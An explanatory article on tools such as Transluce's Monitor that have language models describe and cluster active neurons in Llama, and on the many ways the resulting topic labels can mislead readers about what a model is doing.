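# Misleading language-model summaries of groups of active neurons

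## How active neurons become a written summary

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a model turns its input into its output by examining the numbers inside it. A language model contains hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons, and many of them are active whenever it answers a question. Since 2024, researchers have built tools that collect the active neurons, sort them by topic and have a second language model name each group. The user sees a short list of themes next to the model's answer. The list reads like an account of what the model was thinking about, but it can be wrong even when it is coherent.

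Monitor, which the non-profit lab Transluce released in October 2024, is an early tool of this kind. It works on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ("Llama" from here on), a small chat model whose weights Meta has published. Monitor starts with single neurons and produces its list of themes through a series of steps, several of which a language model carries out.

### Neurons, exemplars and descriptions

Llama reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token it keeps a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes this vector through 32 layers that each add something to it. Part of each layer, the attention block, carries information from one token to another. The rest is an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each token's vector separately and has 14,336 neurons. A neuron's output on a given token is one number, its activation. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling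 Automatic Neuron Description*, give the formula for Llama, which in slightly simpler notation is:

activation = SiLU(a · z) × (b · z)

The MLP's input vector is z, and a and b are two lists of weights set for this neuron during training. Each dot product measures how well z matches one of the lists. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. The second factor can be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the neuron's activation can be too, and the two signs can correspond to different subjects. Choi and colleagues show one neuron whose activation is strongly negative on passages about Portland, Puget Sound and other places in the Pacific Northwest, and strongly positive on phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra".

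An activation is a number, such as 2.4 for a neuron in layer 20 on the token "11", and nobody can say what it means by itself. Researchers therefore run the model over a large collection of text and keep the passages on which the neuron fires hardest, called its exemplars. The research group EleutherAI gives an easy example, where the firing words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye". Most people would guess that the unit responds to idioms. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP neurons*, a public collection of such passages for a slightly older Llama, includes a neuron that fires where a text mentions derivatives. A phrase that states this kind of guess is called a description.

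Language models can do the guessing too. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write explanations, which OpenAI called imperfect, for every neuron in the much older GPT-2. Choi and colleagues later described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama, with more checking. They drew exemplars from a million chat conversations and ten billion tokens of web text, in excerpts of up to 95 tokens, and kept separate sets for each neuron's positive and negative directions. An explainer, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini they had fine-tuned for this task, read 10 to 20 exemplars with the strongest tokens highlighted and wrote 25 candidate descriptions.

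They used another model, the simulator, to choose among the candidates. It received a candidate description and some text that the explainer had not seen, and predicted the neuron's activation on every token. A candidate's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a useless description. The test text was mostly passages on which the neuron fires strongly, plus a few random ones to lower the score of any description broad enough to fit all text. The highest-scoring candidate went into the database.

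One neuron in Llama's last layer shows why scoring the candidate descriptions was useful. Its exemplars include a notice to shareholders, a bug report and passages in Russian and Italian. A candidate description about technical information or official documentation scored 0.01, while another that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86.

### From a question to a list of clusters

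Monitor works from these descriptions. Transluce produced them once, for about $21,000 in model calls and computing time, so that the interface only has to look them up. Each description is a phrase for one neuron and one direction, and it does not depend on the question a user later asks.

When asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger, Llama wrongly answers 9.11, and a user may want to know why. Monitor runs the exchange through Llama and records every neuron's activation on every token. This produces a table with a row for each token and a column for each of the nearly half a million neurons.

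Ranking cuts the table down to the neurons most worth a look. Monitor can rank by activation, which requires nothing beyond the table. It can also rank by attribution, an estimate of how much each neuron affected a chosen output, such as the token with which Llama commits itself to the wrong number. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, compute attribution in the usual way, by multiplying a neuron's activation by a gradient:

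attribution = m × ∂y/∂m

In this formula, m is the neuron's activation and y is a score for the output. Arora and colleagues take y to be the sum of the logits for the five most likely next tokens, where a logit is the raw score the model gives a token. The gradient ∂y/∂m is the rate at which y rises as m rises. If a neuron has an activation of 4 and a gradient of 0.5, its attribution is 2, meaning that setting its activation to zero should lower y by about 2. This figure is approximate because the gradient is measured at the current activation and may change as the activation falls to zero.

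Activation and attribution can rank neurons very differently. A neuron that fires strongly on "9.11" but has no influence on the answer will rank near the top by activation and near the bottom by attribution. With either measure, this step produces a much shorter list of neurons, whose length and contents also depend on Monitor's filter settings.

The interface then replaces each neuron on the list with its stored description and sorts these descriptions in the steps that follow. GPT-4o mini first shortens them, because they can be long and full of quoted examples, such as "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning (e.g., "off-policy", "learning", "confidence rate")" from the database. Something like "reinforcement learning terms" would be enough for sorting by topic. Removing the quoted examples makes two descriptions of the same topic more likely to be treated as similar in the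 next step, even if their examples differed.

An embedding model then converts each shortened phrase into a vector, and phrases with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. This lets a program measure how close "terrorist attacks" is to "events of September 2001", which it could not do by comparing letters. A clustering algorithm then puts neurons whose vectors are close enough, by a threshold that Transluce chose, into unnamed groups.

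A language model, the summarizer, reads the descriptions in each group and writes a short cluster label. Each group also gets a rating from 1 to 7 for how similar its members are in meaning, which helps the user skip groups whose members have little in common. The rating doesn't measure accuracy, so a group of very similar but mistaken descriptions can get a 7.

This method predates Monitor. Willison's blog note on the OpenAI paper, which has the same title as the paper, quotes a passage in which OpenAI's researchers embed their neuron explanations, cluster them and ask GPT-4 to label each cluster. Monitor applies the idea to the neurons that a single conversation activates.

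Transluce displays the clusters in a part of the screen called the AI linter. In programming, a linter is a tool that marks suspicious lines of code for someone to check. For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the linter shows clusters about the September 11 attacks, gravity and Bible verses. These topics are unrelated to comparing decimals, but each is linked to the digits. Americans write the date of the attacks as 9/11, objects near the Earth's surface accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, and Bibles number their text by chapter and verse.

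The screen contains only labels, and the reader supplies the explanation that connects them. A reader might quickly think that perhaps Llama treated the numbers as dates or Bible verses and picked the later one, since 11 comes after 8 in a calendar or a chapter. This explanation is plausible and may be right, but it is the reader's inference.

### Active, represents, drives

A user who sees "September 11" on the screen may conclude that certain neurons are active, that those neurons represent the attacks, or that the attacks are part of the reason for Llama's wrong answer. People move from one of these claims to another without noticing, though the evidence for each is very different.

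Monitor measures each neuron's activation directly, and anyone with Llama's weights can run the same text and get the same numbers, apart from rounding. SiLU almost never outputs exactly zero, so nearly every neuron has some activation on nearly every token, and "active" has to mean "active enough to pass a cutoff". A list that Monitor has ranked by attribution may even include neurons whose activation is unremarkable. These qualifications don't make it doubtful that the neurons are active, but their activity doesn't show what they have to do with September 11.

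Showing that the neurons *represent* the topic requires evidence about how they behave on many other texts. The description has to predict where a neuron fires, and where it stays quiet, on passages that weren't used to write it. Exemplars are poor evidence of where a neuron stays quiet, because researchers picked them because the neuron fires on them. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing the units inside models, warns that the strongest examples can mislead, so it lets users try a unit on new text. Choi and colleagues encountered this problem in Monitor, where they found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content.

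The Bible cluster in the 9.8 example therefore has more than one possible explanation. Llama may be treating 9.11 as a verse number. Or these neurons may respond to some pattern in digits and punctuation that verse numbers share with decimals, and the explainer wrote "Bible" because the exemplars contained scripture. A user can begin to separate the two by asking Llama about prices, software versions and lengths in metres. If the same neurons fire as hard on those, "Bible verses" is too narrow a name. A user can also check which tokens in the question caused the firing. Arora and colleagues do this with the same multiplication as before, but with the input tokens in place of the neuron and the neuron in place of the output.

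The claim that the topic *drives* the answer is causal, so it takes an intervention to support it. Researchers have to change the neurons' values while Llama processes the same question and see whether the answer changes. They call this steering, or ablation when they set the values to zero. The answer should change more often than it does after similar treatment of a similar number of other neurons, because a large enough disturbance anywhere in a network can alter its output. Attribution is some evidence of cause, though it only estimates what an intervention would do, and the 1 to 7 rating is no evidence of it. Transluce did ablate neurons for the 9.8 question.

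Evidence that neurons "drive" a mistake does not prove the other claims about them, including what they represent. Suppose that silencing the "Bible verses" neurons makes Llama answer correctly every time, and that silencing other neurons never does. The "Bible verses" neurons then matter to the mistake, but they might still be mislabeled neurons for numbered lists. The explanation about Bible verses would then be false, and the ablation would not reveal the error. A label that names a cause needs evidence for both "represents" and "drives", for the same neurons.

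### The case for building them anyway

The first argument for such interfaces is that a model produces too many activations for anyone to read. A conversation of only 30 tokens produces nearly 14 million activations in Llama's MLP neurons, and Transluce's founding letter describes neuron activations as "megabytes of arbitrary floating-point numbers". Writing the descriptions by hand is also impractical. In Choi and colleagues' comparison, a human expert needed about 3.6 minutes per neuron to describe just one direction. At that speed, one person would need about 55,000 hours, or more than 27 working years, to describe both directions of every neuron in Llama. Even a finished set of descriptions is too much to read through, which is why Choi and colleagues list clustering among the features that proved useful in their early user trials. They add that the linter sometimes fails to bring up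 informative clusters.

Transluce argues in its founding letter that tools for understanding AI have to be scalable and open. By scalable, it means that AI systems do much of the explaining. Openness lets outsiders examine the tools and improve them. Monitor's design follows from both principles. A user can open a cluster to see its neurons, read each neuron's description and look at the exemplars behind it. Someone who doubts the label "Bible verses" can read the passages and decide whether they are scripture. Transluce describes Monitor as leaving it to the user to form hypotheses.

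A comment under the founding letter describes the interface in use. The commenter asked Llama how many rs there are in "berry", and Llama answered zero. Monitor showed clusters about currency and Indian cities, which suggested that Llama had interpreted "rs" as Rs, the abbreviation for rupees. When the commenter suppressed those neurons, Llama correctly answered two. The clusters were useful because they suggested an explanation that few people would have thought of from the wrong answer alone. However, the episode is weak evidence for that explanation, because it covers only one question and the comment doesn't mention suppressing unrelated neurons for comparison.

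The defence that Monitor only offers hypotheses is fair for users who, like this commenter, go on to test something. It is weaker for users who only read the labels, because a fluent label gives them no particular reason to open the cluster, which contains all the evidence that could show the label is wrong.

### Later systems, and whether Monitor still runs

More recent systems start from an attribution graph, a diagram of the units that contributed to one output and their estimated effects on each other. Anthropic released software for drawing these graphs in *Open source circuit tracing* (2025), cautioning that they reveal a model's steps only partially. Researchers had been sorting the units by hand into named groups, or supernodes, which can take one to two hours per graph. Arora and colleagues' ADAG, from Transluce and Stanford, groups neurons by the input tokens that make them fire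 and the output tokens they promote or suppress, then uses language models to describe each group. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) give descriptions of the units to the language model GPT-5 mini, which both groups and names them. Their units are mostly features, which many researchers use in place of neurons. A feature is a direction in a model's activity that a separate network has learned.

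Monitor's code is still public. Transluce (2024) released it under the permissive MIT licence in a repository dated 31 October 2024, eight days after the launch, and Transluce's GitHub page, *Open & Scalable Technology for Understanding AI Systems*, features it at the top. To run a copy, a user needs access keys from OpenAI and Anthropic and permission to download Llama's weights. The future of the hosted version is less certain. In November 2026 the product menu on Transluce's *Research* page listed Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, but not Monitor. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* introduced a comparable public interface for Llama-3-8B, but it is already gone, and the company marked it as deprecated in February 2026. People who only want to look up neurons have more options than in 2024. On 9 November 2026 Neuronpedia's *The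 Residual Stream* announced pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models.

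## Errors in the descriptions of single neurons

Monitor works from stored descriptions, so a mistake in one neuron's description carries over to that neuron's cluster, and perhaps to the cluster label. Mistakes can arise when the explainer is given a small, unusual sample of text, and the simulator may miss them because its test sample is unusual in the same way.

### How to read the scores

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama to serve as the simulator. It rates each token from 0 to 10, so given a description about submission deadlines, it should rate some of the tokens in "Submissions are due September 1st" highly. The test uses the 20 held-out passages on which the neuron fires most strongly and five random passages, and the score is a single correlation over all their tokens.

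One of the paper's authors, acting as an expert, also described 100 random neurons for comparison with the explainer. The expert saw the same exemplars as the explainer, and could score a draft with the simulator and then improve it. The expert wrote roughly three descriptions per neuron, while the explainer wrote 25. On fresh passages, the explainer's best descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the expert's best scored 0.55. The explainer did better on 75 of the 100 neurons.

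The simulator had learned from descriptions by a similar explainer, so it might have favoured that style. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with a larger Llama model that they had not fine-tuned. The explainer still scored higher, on 65 neurons, but the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34. The descriptions had not changed, so a score depends on the simulator as well as the description. In their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, Feldhus and Kopf (2025) also note that a high score may come from a good description or from the simulator's skill at matching patterns.

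Even the higher average correlation, 0.61, accounts for only about 37% of the variation in activation (0.61 squared). The expert and the explainer also tended to score badly on the same neurons. Some neurons may have no accurate short description, or may have one that their strongest exemplars don't reveal. A better writer would not help much in either case.

### Exemplars that show one part of a neuron's range

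A description can fit every exemplar and still be wrong about the neuron, because the exemplars depend on which texts the researchers searched. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which studied an older language model from Google. Their "neurons" are the 768 numbers in the final-layer vector that BERT produces for a sentence, rather than MLP units. The researchers still interpreted each one in the usual way, by reading the sentences that gave it the highest values.

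For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, such as 15 September 1940. Those from a collection of novels described people pulling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of bags and pockets. A description based on only one of these collections would have been clear and confident, but it would have failed on the other two.

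Neuron 221 was not unusual, since neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text. The patterns were really in the sentences. Annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether they were a neuron's top sentences or random ones, and agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets of top sentences but only 14% of the random sets.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar vectors, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences furthest along any direction are therefore often close together, and they have something in common whether or not BERT uses that direction. The researchers tested this with random directions, and annotators found patterns in 82% of the resulting sets of sentences. A clear theme among a neuron's top sentences is thus weak evidence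 that the neuron represents that theme.

Choi and colleagues searched a much wider mix of text, which makes a quirk of one website less likely to determine the description. But their explainer is still given only the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. They note that neurons with high attribution in a conversation can have activations below that range, and that the descriptions may not fit such text. Monitor may therefore pick a neuron because of a moderate activation and then show a description based on extreme ones.

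### Descriptions that cover too much or too little

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 descriptions from those that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%, and built two sets of sentences for each. The first set contained words and phrases that GPT-3.5 had supplied to fit the description. The second contained phrases on which the neuron fired, which the researchers found by searching a large body of text. GPT-3.5 then judged whether each phrase in the second set fit the description.

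The neurons fired on 64% of the phrases that fit their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the phrases on which the neurons fired, so a typical description was both too broad and too narrow. The neuron described as "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday but not in one about Thursday, and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. The neuron described as "color-related words" did not fire on magenta but fired in a sentence about someone opening a bakery. Even within this top group, a higher score from OpenAI's simulator did not predict better results in the new test (the correlation was −0.1).

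Huang and colleagues use a simple example to show how a bad description can get a high score. Suppose that a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the simulator makes a mistake only if "2001" turns up in the test. The strongest exemplars all contain "2000", so the error will usually have to show up in the random passages, and OpenAI used five of these. If one passage in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that at least one of the five does is

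1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.5%

The description could therefore get a perfect score in more than 99% of tests. Choi and colleagues also use five random passages, so their scores have the same weakness. They write that their trials with Monitor showed the need for a measure of precision, which would also check related text on which the neuron should not activate.

*FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) applied such a measure to Transluce's descriptions of 1,000 random neurons from one layer of Llama. Its "purity" score is high when a neuron's strong activations occur only on text that fits the description. Many descriptions with high simulator scores had low purity. The 10% with the best simulator scores had lower purity than the rest and were only slightly better on two other measures. Puri and colleagues suggest this happened because Transluce trained its explainer on descriptions that did well with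 the simulator. Their own descriptions had much higher purity, though they were slightly less useful for writing new text that makes the neuron fire.

It is worth testing separately whether new examples written from a description activate the unit. Puri and colleagues discuss a unit that responds to the expression "under someone's belt" but is described as "belt". The description seems to fit the real passages that activate the unit, since they all contain the word. But a language model writing new examples from the description will produce sentences about ordinary belts, which won't activate the unit. In a cluster, this unit might end up under "clothing".

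### Neurons that respond to several things

Some neurons have no single correct description because they are polysemantic. An explainer that has to write one phrase can name only the most common subject or choose a phrase vague enough to cover them all. Either choice causes problems later. If a neuron responds to both chess and tax law but its description mentions only chess, "chess" can appear when someone asks about taxes.

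Kopf and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, deal with this by sorting a neuron's exemplars before describing them. They collect 1,000 passages from the top 1% of the neuron's activations, divide them by meaning into five groups, and have a language model describe each group separately. OpenAI had labelled one neuron in GPT-2 XL "possibly monosemantic" (responding to one thing), but the descriptions this method produced for it included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and the articles "a" and "an".

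To check the descriptions, Kopf and colleagues had a model write text to fit each one and compared the neuron's activations on this text with its activations on ordinary text. Their score is the probability that the neuron fires more strongly on the text written to fit, so chance is 0.5. The best of a neuron's five descriptions averaged 0.85, but the best of five descriptions taken from other neurons still averaged 0.65. The average over all five was 0.65 for the neuron's own descriptions and 0.52 for those from other neurons. Splitting the exemplars does uncover subjects that a single phrase would hide, but many of the extra descriptions are weak.

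The more common response is to describe features instead of neurons. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives polysemantic neurons as a reason. Features tend to have fewer unrelated meanings, but Puri and colleagues found them harder to describe well than MLP neurons.

### Causes far from the highlighted token

The highlighting in the exemplars encourages the explainer to describe the highlighted tokens. But attention brings in information from earlier in the text, so a neuron can fire on one token because of a much earlier one. Suppose a neuron fires on "was" and "had" in obituaries because the obituaries open with the news of a death. Only "was" and "had" would be highlighted, so "past-tense verbs" would look like a reasonable description.

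Arora and colleagues call this problem locality bias and measured how common it could be in Llama. They took 128 random neurons from each layer and found each neuron's 20 strongest exemplars, for both positive and negative activations, in 1,000 web documents cut to 128 tokens. They then used attribution to estimate how much each earlier token contributed to the firing. The eight preceding tokens explained the firing well only in the first three of Llama's 32 layers. In later layers, tokens further back accounted for a growing share of it.

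These figures leave out the special token that marks the beginning of a text. In the later layers it receives most of the attribution, probably for reasons that have little to do with the content. The figures are also estimates, since the researchers did not delete the earlier tokens to see whether the neurons stopped firing. They show that the highlighted words are often a poor guide to what made a neuron fire, but not that most descriptions in the later layers are wrong. An explainer can read the whole of each exemplar and may notice, for example, that every one is an obituary.

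To address this, Arora and colleagues highlight the tokens that contributed to the neuron's firing instead of the tokens where it fired. In the obituary example, the highlight would move to the news of the death. This helps only if the excerpt includes the cause. Choi and colleagues' excerpts are too short to show that a neuron responds to something several paragraphs earlier.

### What a neuron does to the output

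The text that makes a neuron fire can be quite different from what the neuron contributes to the answer. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a unit that fires mainly on text about business and competition, and makes words about war more likely. Together, the text and the effect suggest that the unit helps to produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", whereas the text alone would have suggested "business".

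Huang and colleagues had already tested whether OpenAI's descriptions could identify neurons that affect the output. They ran the model on one text while giving some of its neurons the values they had on another. For example, the model processes "The year after 2023 is" with those neurons set to their values from "The year after 2000 is". If those neurons represent the year, the model should output 2001. The researchers used tasks about numbers, verb tenses and capital cities, and chose neurons by their descriptions, at random, or by how closely their activations followed the concept.

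On most tasks, the neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as the random ones. Numbers were the only exception, and the effect there was still modest. The neurons whose activations followed the concept had a much larger effect, so the model did have neurons that mattered to these tasks, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them. GPT-2 XL and its descriptions are old, so we can't infer from this result how well Transluce's descriptions would do. However, a high simulator score would not rule out the same problem.

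Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried two ways to describe a unit by its effects. The first, VocabProj, needs no text at all. When a neuron fires, it adds a fixed vector v, scaled by its activation, to the model's running vector for that token. Multiplying v by the matrix that the model uses to produce its output gives a score for every token in the vocabulary:

w = U × norm(v)

Here U is the output matrix and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before it. The neuron directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores in w and suppresses those with the lowest. An explainer uses both lists to generate a description. The second method, TokenChange, holds the neuron at a high value while the model processes random text, and records which tokens' logits change most. It takes more computation but also captures effects that pass through later layers.

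The researchers then tested whether each description could predict what makes a unit fire and what the unit does to the output. For the first test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the unit's average activation was higher on the first five. On Llama's neurons, Transluce's descriptions passed 90% of the time, against 71% for VocabProj and 74% for TokenChange. The test is fairly easy, since an unrelated description would pass about half the time.

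For the second test, the researchers amplified a unit while the model wrote text, and did the same with two random units. A judge then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description. Methods based on output did better on this test than those based on exemplars, often by a wide margin. Descriptions that used both kinds of evidence usually did best overall, and on Gemma-2 they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on both tests. But for units in MLP layers, success rates on the second test reached only about 45 to 50%, compared with 33% for guessing.

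Output-based descriptions help, but they leave many of a neuron's effects unexplained. They also work less well in early layers, where a neuron acts mostly on other neurons and has little direct influence on the next word. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) therefore uses exemplars to describe early units and promoted tokens to describe later ones. The 2026 systems use both kinds of evidence. Patel and colleagues give their explainer a feature's exemplars along with the tokens it promotes and suppresses, and Arora and colleagues write separate descriptions of causes and effects. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) extends the idea to models that read images. It amplifies a feature while the model processes a blank white image and asks the model what it sees.

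### Why mistakes do not cancel in a cluster

Patel and colleagues measured how often a judge, also a language model, could match their descriptions to the right feature. The judge saw the evidence for one feature and ten descriptions, nine of which belonged to other features. It picked the right description 79.9% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. In a second test, it saw one description and ten passages, and had to find the five that activated the feature. It scored 85.4%, compared with 50% for guessing.

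These results show that the descriptions contain information about the features, but not that four out of five are accurate. A description only has to fit better than nine others, so the judge would choose "cities" for a feature that responds only to Dallas if no other candidate mentioned places. The judge may also pass over an accurate description because it confuses it with another accurate one that is nearly the same. The judge and the explainer were both GPT-5 mini, so they might misread the same exemplars in the same way.

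Such errors can still mislead when the descriptions in a cluster agree, because there are good reasons to think the mistakes are often not independent. If one description in five was wrong and the mistakes were independent, five descriptions that agree would be very unlikely to all be wrong.

Suppose a user asks a model how much paint a room needs, and five of the active neurons fire on any number followed by a unit, such as "3 litres" or "5 metres". Recipes are full of such phrases, so the strongest exemplars for all five neurons come from recipes. The explainer therefore describes the neurons as "cooking measurements", "recipe quantities", "amounts of ingredients", "baking instructions" and "cups and tablespoons". The summarizer labels the cluster "cooking", and the user concludes that the model is treating the paint as an ingredient.

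Suppose that each of five descriptions has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the mistakes were independent, the chance that all five are wrong would be 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. If a single cause makes all five wrong together, the chance is 20%, the same as for one description, so the other four give no extra protection against error. If half of each description's 20% risk comes from a cause that affects all five at once, the chance that all five are wrong is still about 10%, roughly 300 times the figure for independent mistakes.

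In real systems, errors in the descriptions of different neurons can have several shared causes. The same explainer reads every neuron's exemplars with the same instructions, and the exemplars all come from the same collection of text. The exemplars can also overlap. In Bolukbasi and colleagues' Quora data, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top ten sentences for 56 of BERT's 768 neurons. Patel and colleagues also show their explainer the prompt under study, to help it with ambiguous cases. They tell it not to treat the prompt as proof, but if the explainer relies on the prompt anyway, every description will shift towards the same subject.

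Grouping then makes the agreement look stronger than it is. Monitor clusters neurons by the similarity of their descriptions, so it inevitably produces clusters whose descriptions agree, such as five that all mention cooking. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if five different explainers had read exemplars from five different collections. None of the studies above measured how often descriptions in a cluster share a mistake, so the 20% and 10% here are only illustrative.

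### Checking a description

A user can find many of these errors by opening the exemplars. It helps to read them and write down a guess before reading the description, because a reader who has seen a fluent description can easily overlook whatever it doesn't mention. The text before the highlighted tokens is worth reading as closely as the tokens themselves. If the same passages appear for several neurons in the cluster, those neurons are not separate evidence.

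The next step is to look at weaker activations, especially any close to the neuron's value in the conversation under study. Many interfaces show only the strongest exemplars, so the user may have to run the model on more text and choose passages from several levels of activation. A neuron described as "recipe quantities" might have only recipes among its strongest exemplars, but building plans, medicine doses and running distances among its weaker ones.

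Counterexamples are more informative than further examples that fit. The user can test a description by writing sentences that fit it and others that fit only a rival explanation, then running both through the model. For the paint question, "stir gently until the sauce thickens" is about cooking but has no quantities, while "5 metres of cable" has a quantity but is not about food. If the neurons fire on the cable phrase but not on the sauce phrase, "cooking" is the wrong label. The same sentences can test all five neurons in one run. If three of the neurons respond to the cable phrase and two respond only to the sauce phrase, the cluster has mixed two kinds of neuron and needs splitting before anyone names it.

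## Which neurons the reader is shown

Monitor removes most neurons before the user sees anything. It keeps only the highest-ranked neurons, hides those whose descriptions look unhelpful, and displays only clusters that are large and uniform enough. Each filter has a sensible purpose, but any of them can remove the neurons that explain the answer.

### Ranking by activation or attribution

Neurons have different ranges, so an activation of 3 may be extreme for one and ordinary for another. Monitor therefore divides a neuron's activation by an extreme quantile of that neuron's own activations, a value that it very rarely exceeds:

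relative activation = m / q

Here m is the activation on the token in question and q is the quantile. Monitor's other ranking uses attribution, with the log-probability of a chosen output token as the score:

attribution = m × ∂(log p)/∂m

The probability that Llama gives the token is p. The two rankings can put the same neurons in opposite orders, as these invented numbers show:

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
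|---|---|---|
| Activation (m) | 2 | 3 |
| Extreme quantile (q) | 2.5 | 15 |
| Gradient of log p | 0.02 | 0.3 |
| Relative activation | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Attribution | 0.04 | 0.9 |

Neuron A ranks first by relative activation because it is near the top of its range, although neuron B has a higher raw activation. B ranks first by attribution. Removing B should lower log p by about 0.9, which would reduce the token's probability to about 41% of its original value (e^−0.9). Removing A should reduce it only to about 96%. If A's description is about gravity and B's is about dates, the ranking setting determines which subject the user sees.

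### Why attribution only approximates removal

Attribution is accurate only if the gradient stays roughly constant as the activation falls to zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example where this fails: the output 1 − e^(−5x) rises steeply and then levels off. At x = 1 the slope is 0.034, so the attribution is 0.034, but setting x to zero would lower the output by 0.993. A neuron in this position would get a score about one-thirtieth of its actual effect and could easily drop off the list.

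A more exact formula adds a term for how the slope changes:

effect of removal ≈ m·y′ − ½·m²·y″

The first term is the attribution, where y′ is the gradient of the output score y. The second uses y″, the rate at which the gradient changes. In the example, the second term raises the estimate only from 0.034 to 0.12, because the curve bends so much between 1 and 0. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) handles such cases by dividing the change into several steps and applying the correction at each one. It also reports that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds, so inspecting the neuron's own activation function doesn't reveal it.

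Zhang and Wang measured the error in Llama-3.1-8B by replacing the activations of attention heads, the parts of an attention block, with their values from a slightly altered prompt. For the five heads with the largest real effects, the average error was about 20% of the range of real effects on two tasks and 53% on a task about facts. A five-step correction reduced the error to 4% and 7% on the first two tasks and 49% on the task about facts. Attention heads are much larger units than neurons, so these figures may not apply to Monitor. In other models, the correction made little difference for neurons measured after their activation function, which is where Monitor measures them. Zhang and Wang attribute this to a nearly linear response.

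An error of this kind matters most near the cutoff. One head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its real effect but 27th by attribution, so a list of the top 20 would have left it out. *AtP* (2024) describes another cause of such omissions. A unit can raise the output directly and lower it through later layers, and if these effects cancel in the gradient but not in an actual intervention, the unit gets a score near zero. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports the opposite error for connections between components, where attribution overstated real effects by about a factor of two and fit them weakly (R² = 0.27).

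Zhang and Wang offer a warning score, the size of the second term divided by the size of the first. In Pythia-410M, a small model, a cutoff of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. Most of the flagged estimates were not that far off, but checking all the flagged ones still takes less computation than testing every unit. A builder can ablate the flagged neurons and rank them by the measured effect.

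Researchers also choose how long the list is. ADAG keeps a neuron if its attribution is at least 0.5% of the summed logits. Patel and colleagues take the most influential features until they reach a set share of the total influence, and *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a tool that starts with a similar cutoff. Patel and colleagues had roughly 40 to 80 features per graph when they set the share at 40%, and about 585 when they set it at 70% on a different set of prompts.

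### Neurons with unhelpful descriptions

Even a short list contains many uninformative descriptions, such as "pronouns indicating subjects". Transluce labelled about 1,000 descriptions by hand and fine-tuned a classifier on them. Monitor uses the classifier to hide neurons whose descriptions are syntactic, vague, overly specific or too polysemantic. This makes the list much easier to read, but it also hides important neurons that have poor descriptions.

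In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 10,000 addition problems, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and computed each neuron's attribution on each problem. One neuron in layer 21 contributed almost only when the sum ended in 1. Its average attribution was about 60 times as high on those problems as on the others, yet its stored description is about the conjunction "and" before lists. A neuron for sums ending in 2 has a description that begins "activation occurs before a token", and one for sums ending in 7 has a description about years in texts on US presidents. A classifier could reasonably hide the first as syntactic, the second as vague and the third as overly specific. The researchers found these neurons by comparing attributions with the answers, a method that doesn't depend on the descriptions.

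A neuron with a better description could still be filtered out. The same researchers studied how the base version of Llama chooses "have" over "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". Across four tasks of this kind, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost completely when all the others were held at their average values. Some of these neurons respond to plural nouns in several languages, and others fire before forms of the verb "be". One neuron's description mentions the plural suffix, which is roughly right, but Monitor's filter is designed to remove neurons with this kind of description. A user who asked why Llama wrote "have" would see only the clusters that remained after the grammatical neurons were removed.

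The same could happen when Llama compares 9.8 and 9.11. Suppose it gets the answer wrong because some neurons treat the digits after the point as a whole number, so 11 counts as larger than 8. Accurate descriptions of these neurons would be about digits and punctuation, so the classifier would probably hide the neurons. The panel would still show neurons for September 11, gravity and Bible verses, and a reader would look for the explanation among those.

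### Clusters that are too small or too mixed

Monitor groups the remaining neurons by the wording of their descriptions, and displays a cluster only if it has at least three neurons and a similarity rating of 3 or better. The three-neuron minimum removes coincidental matches, since two similar descriptions can easily turn up in a long list. It also removes any subject for which Llama uses only one or two neurons.

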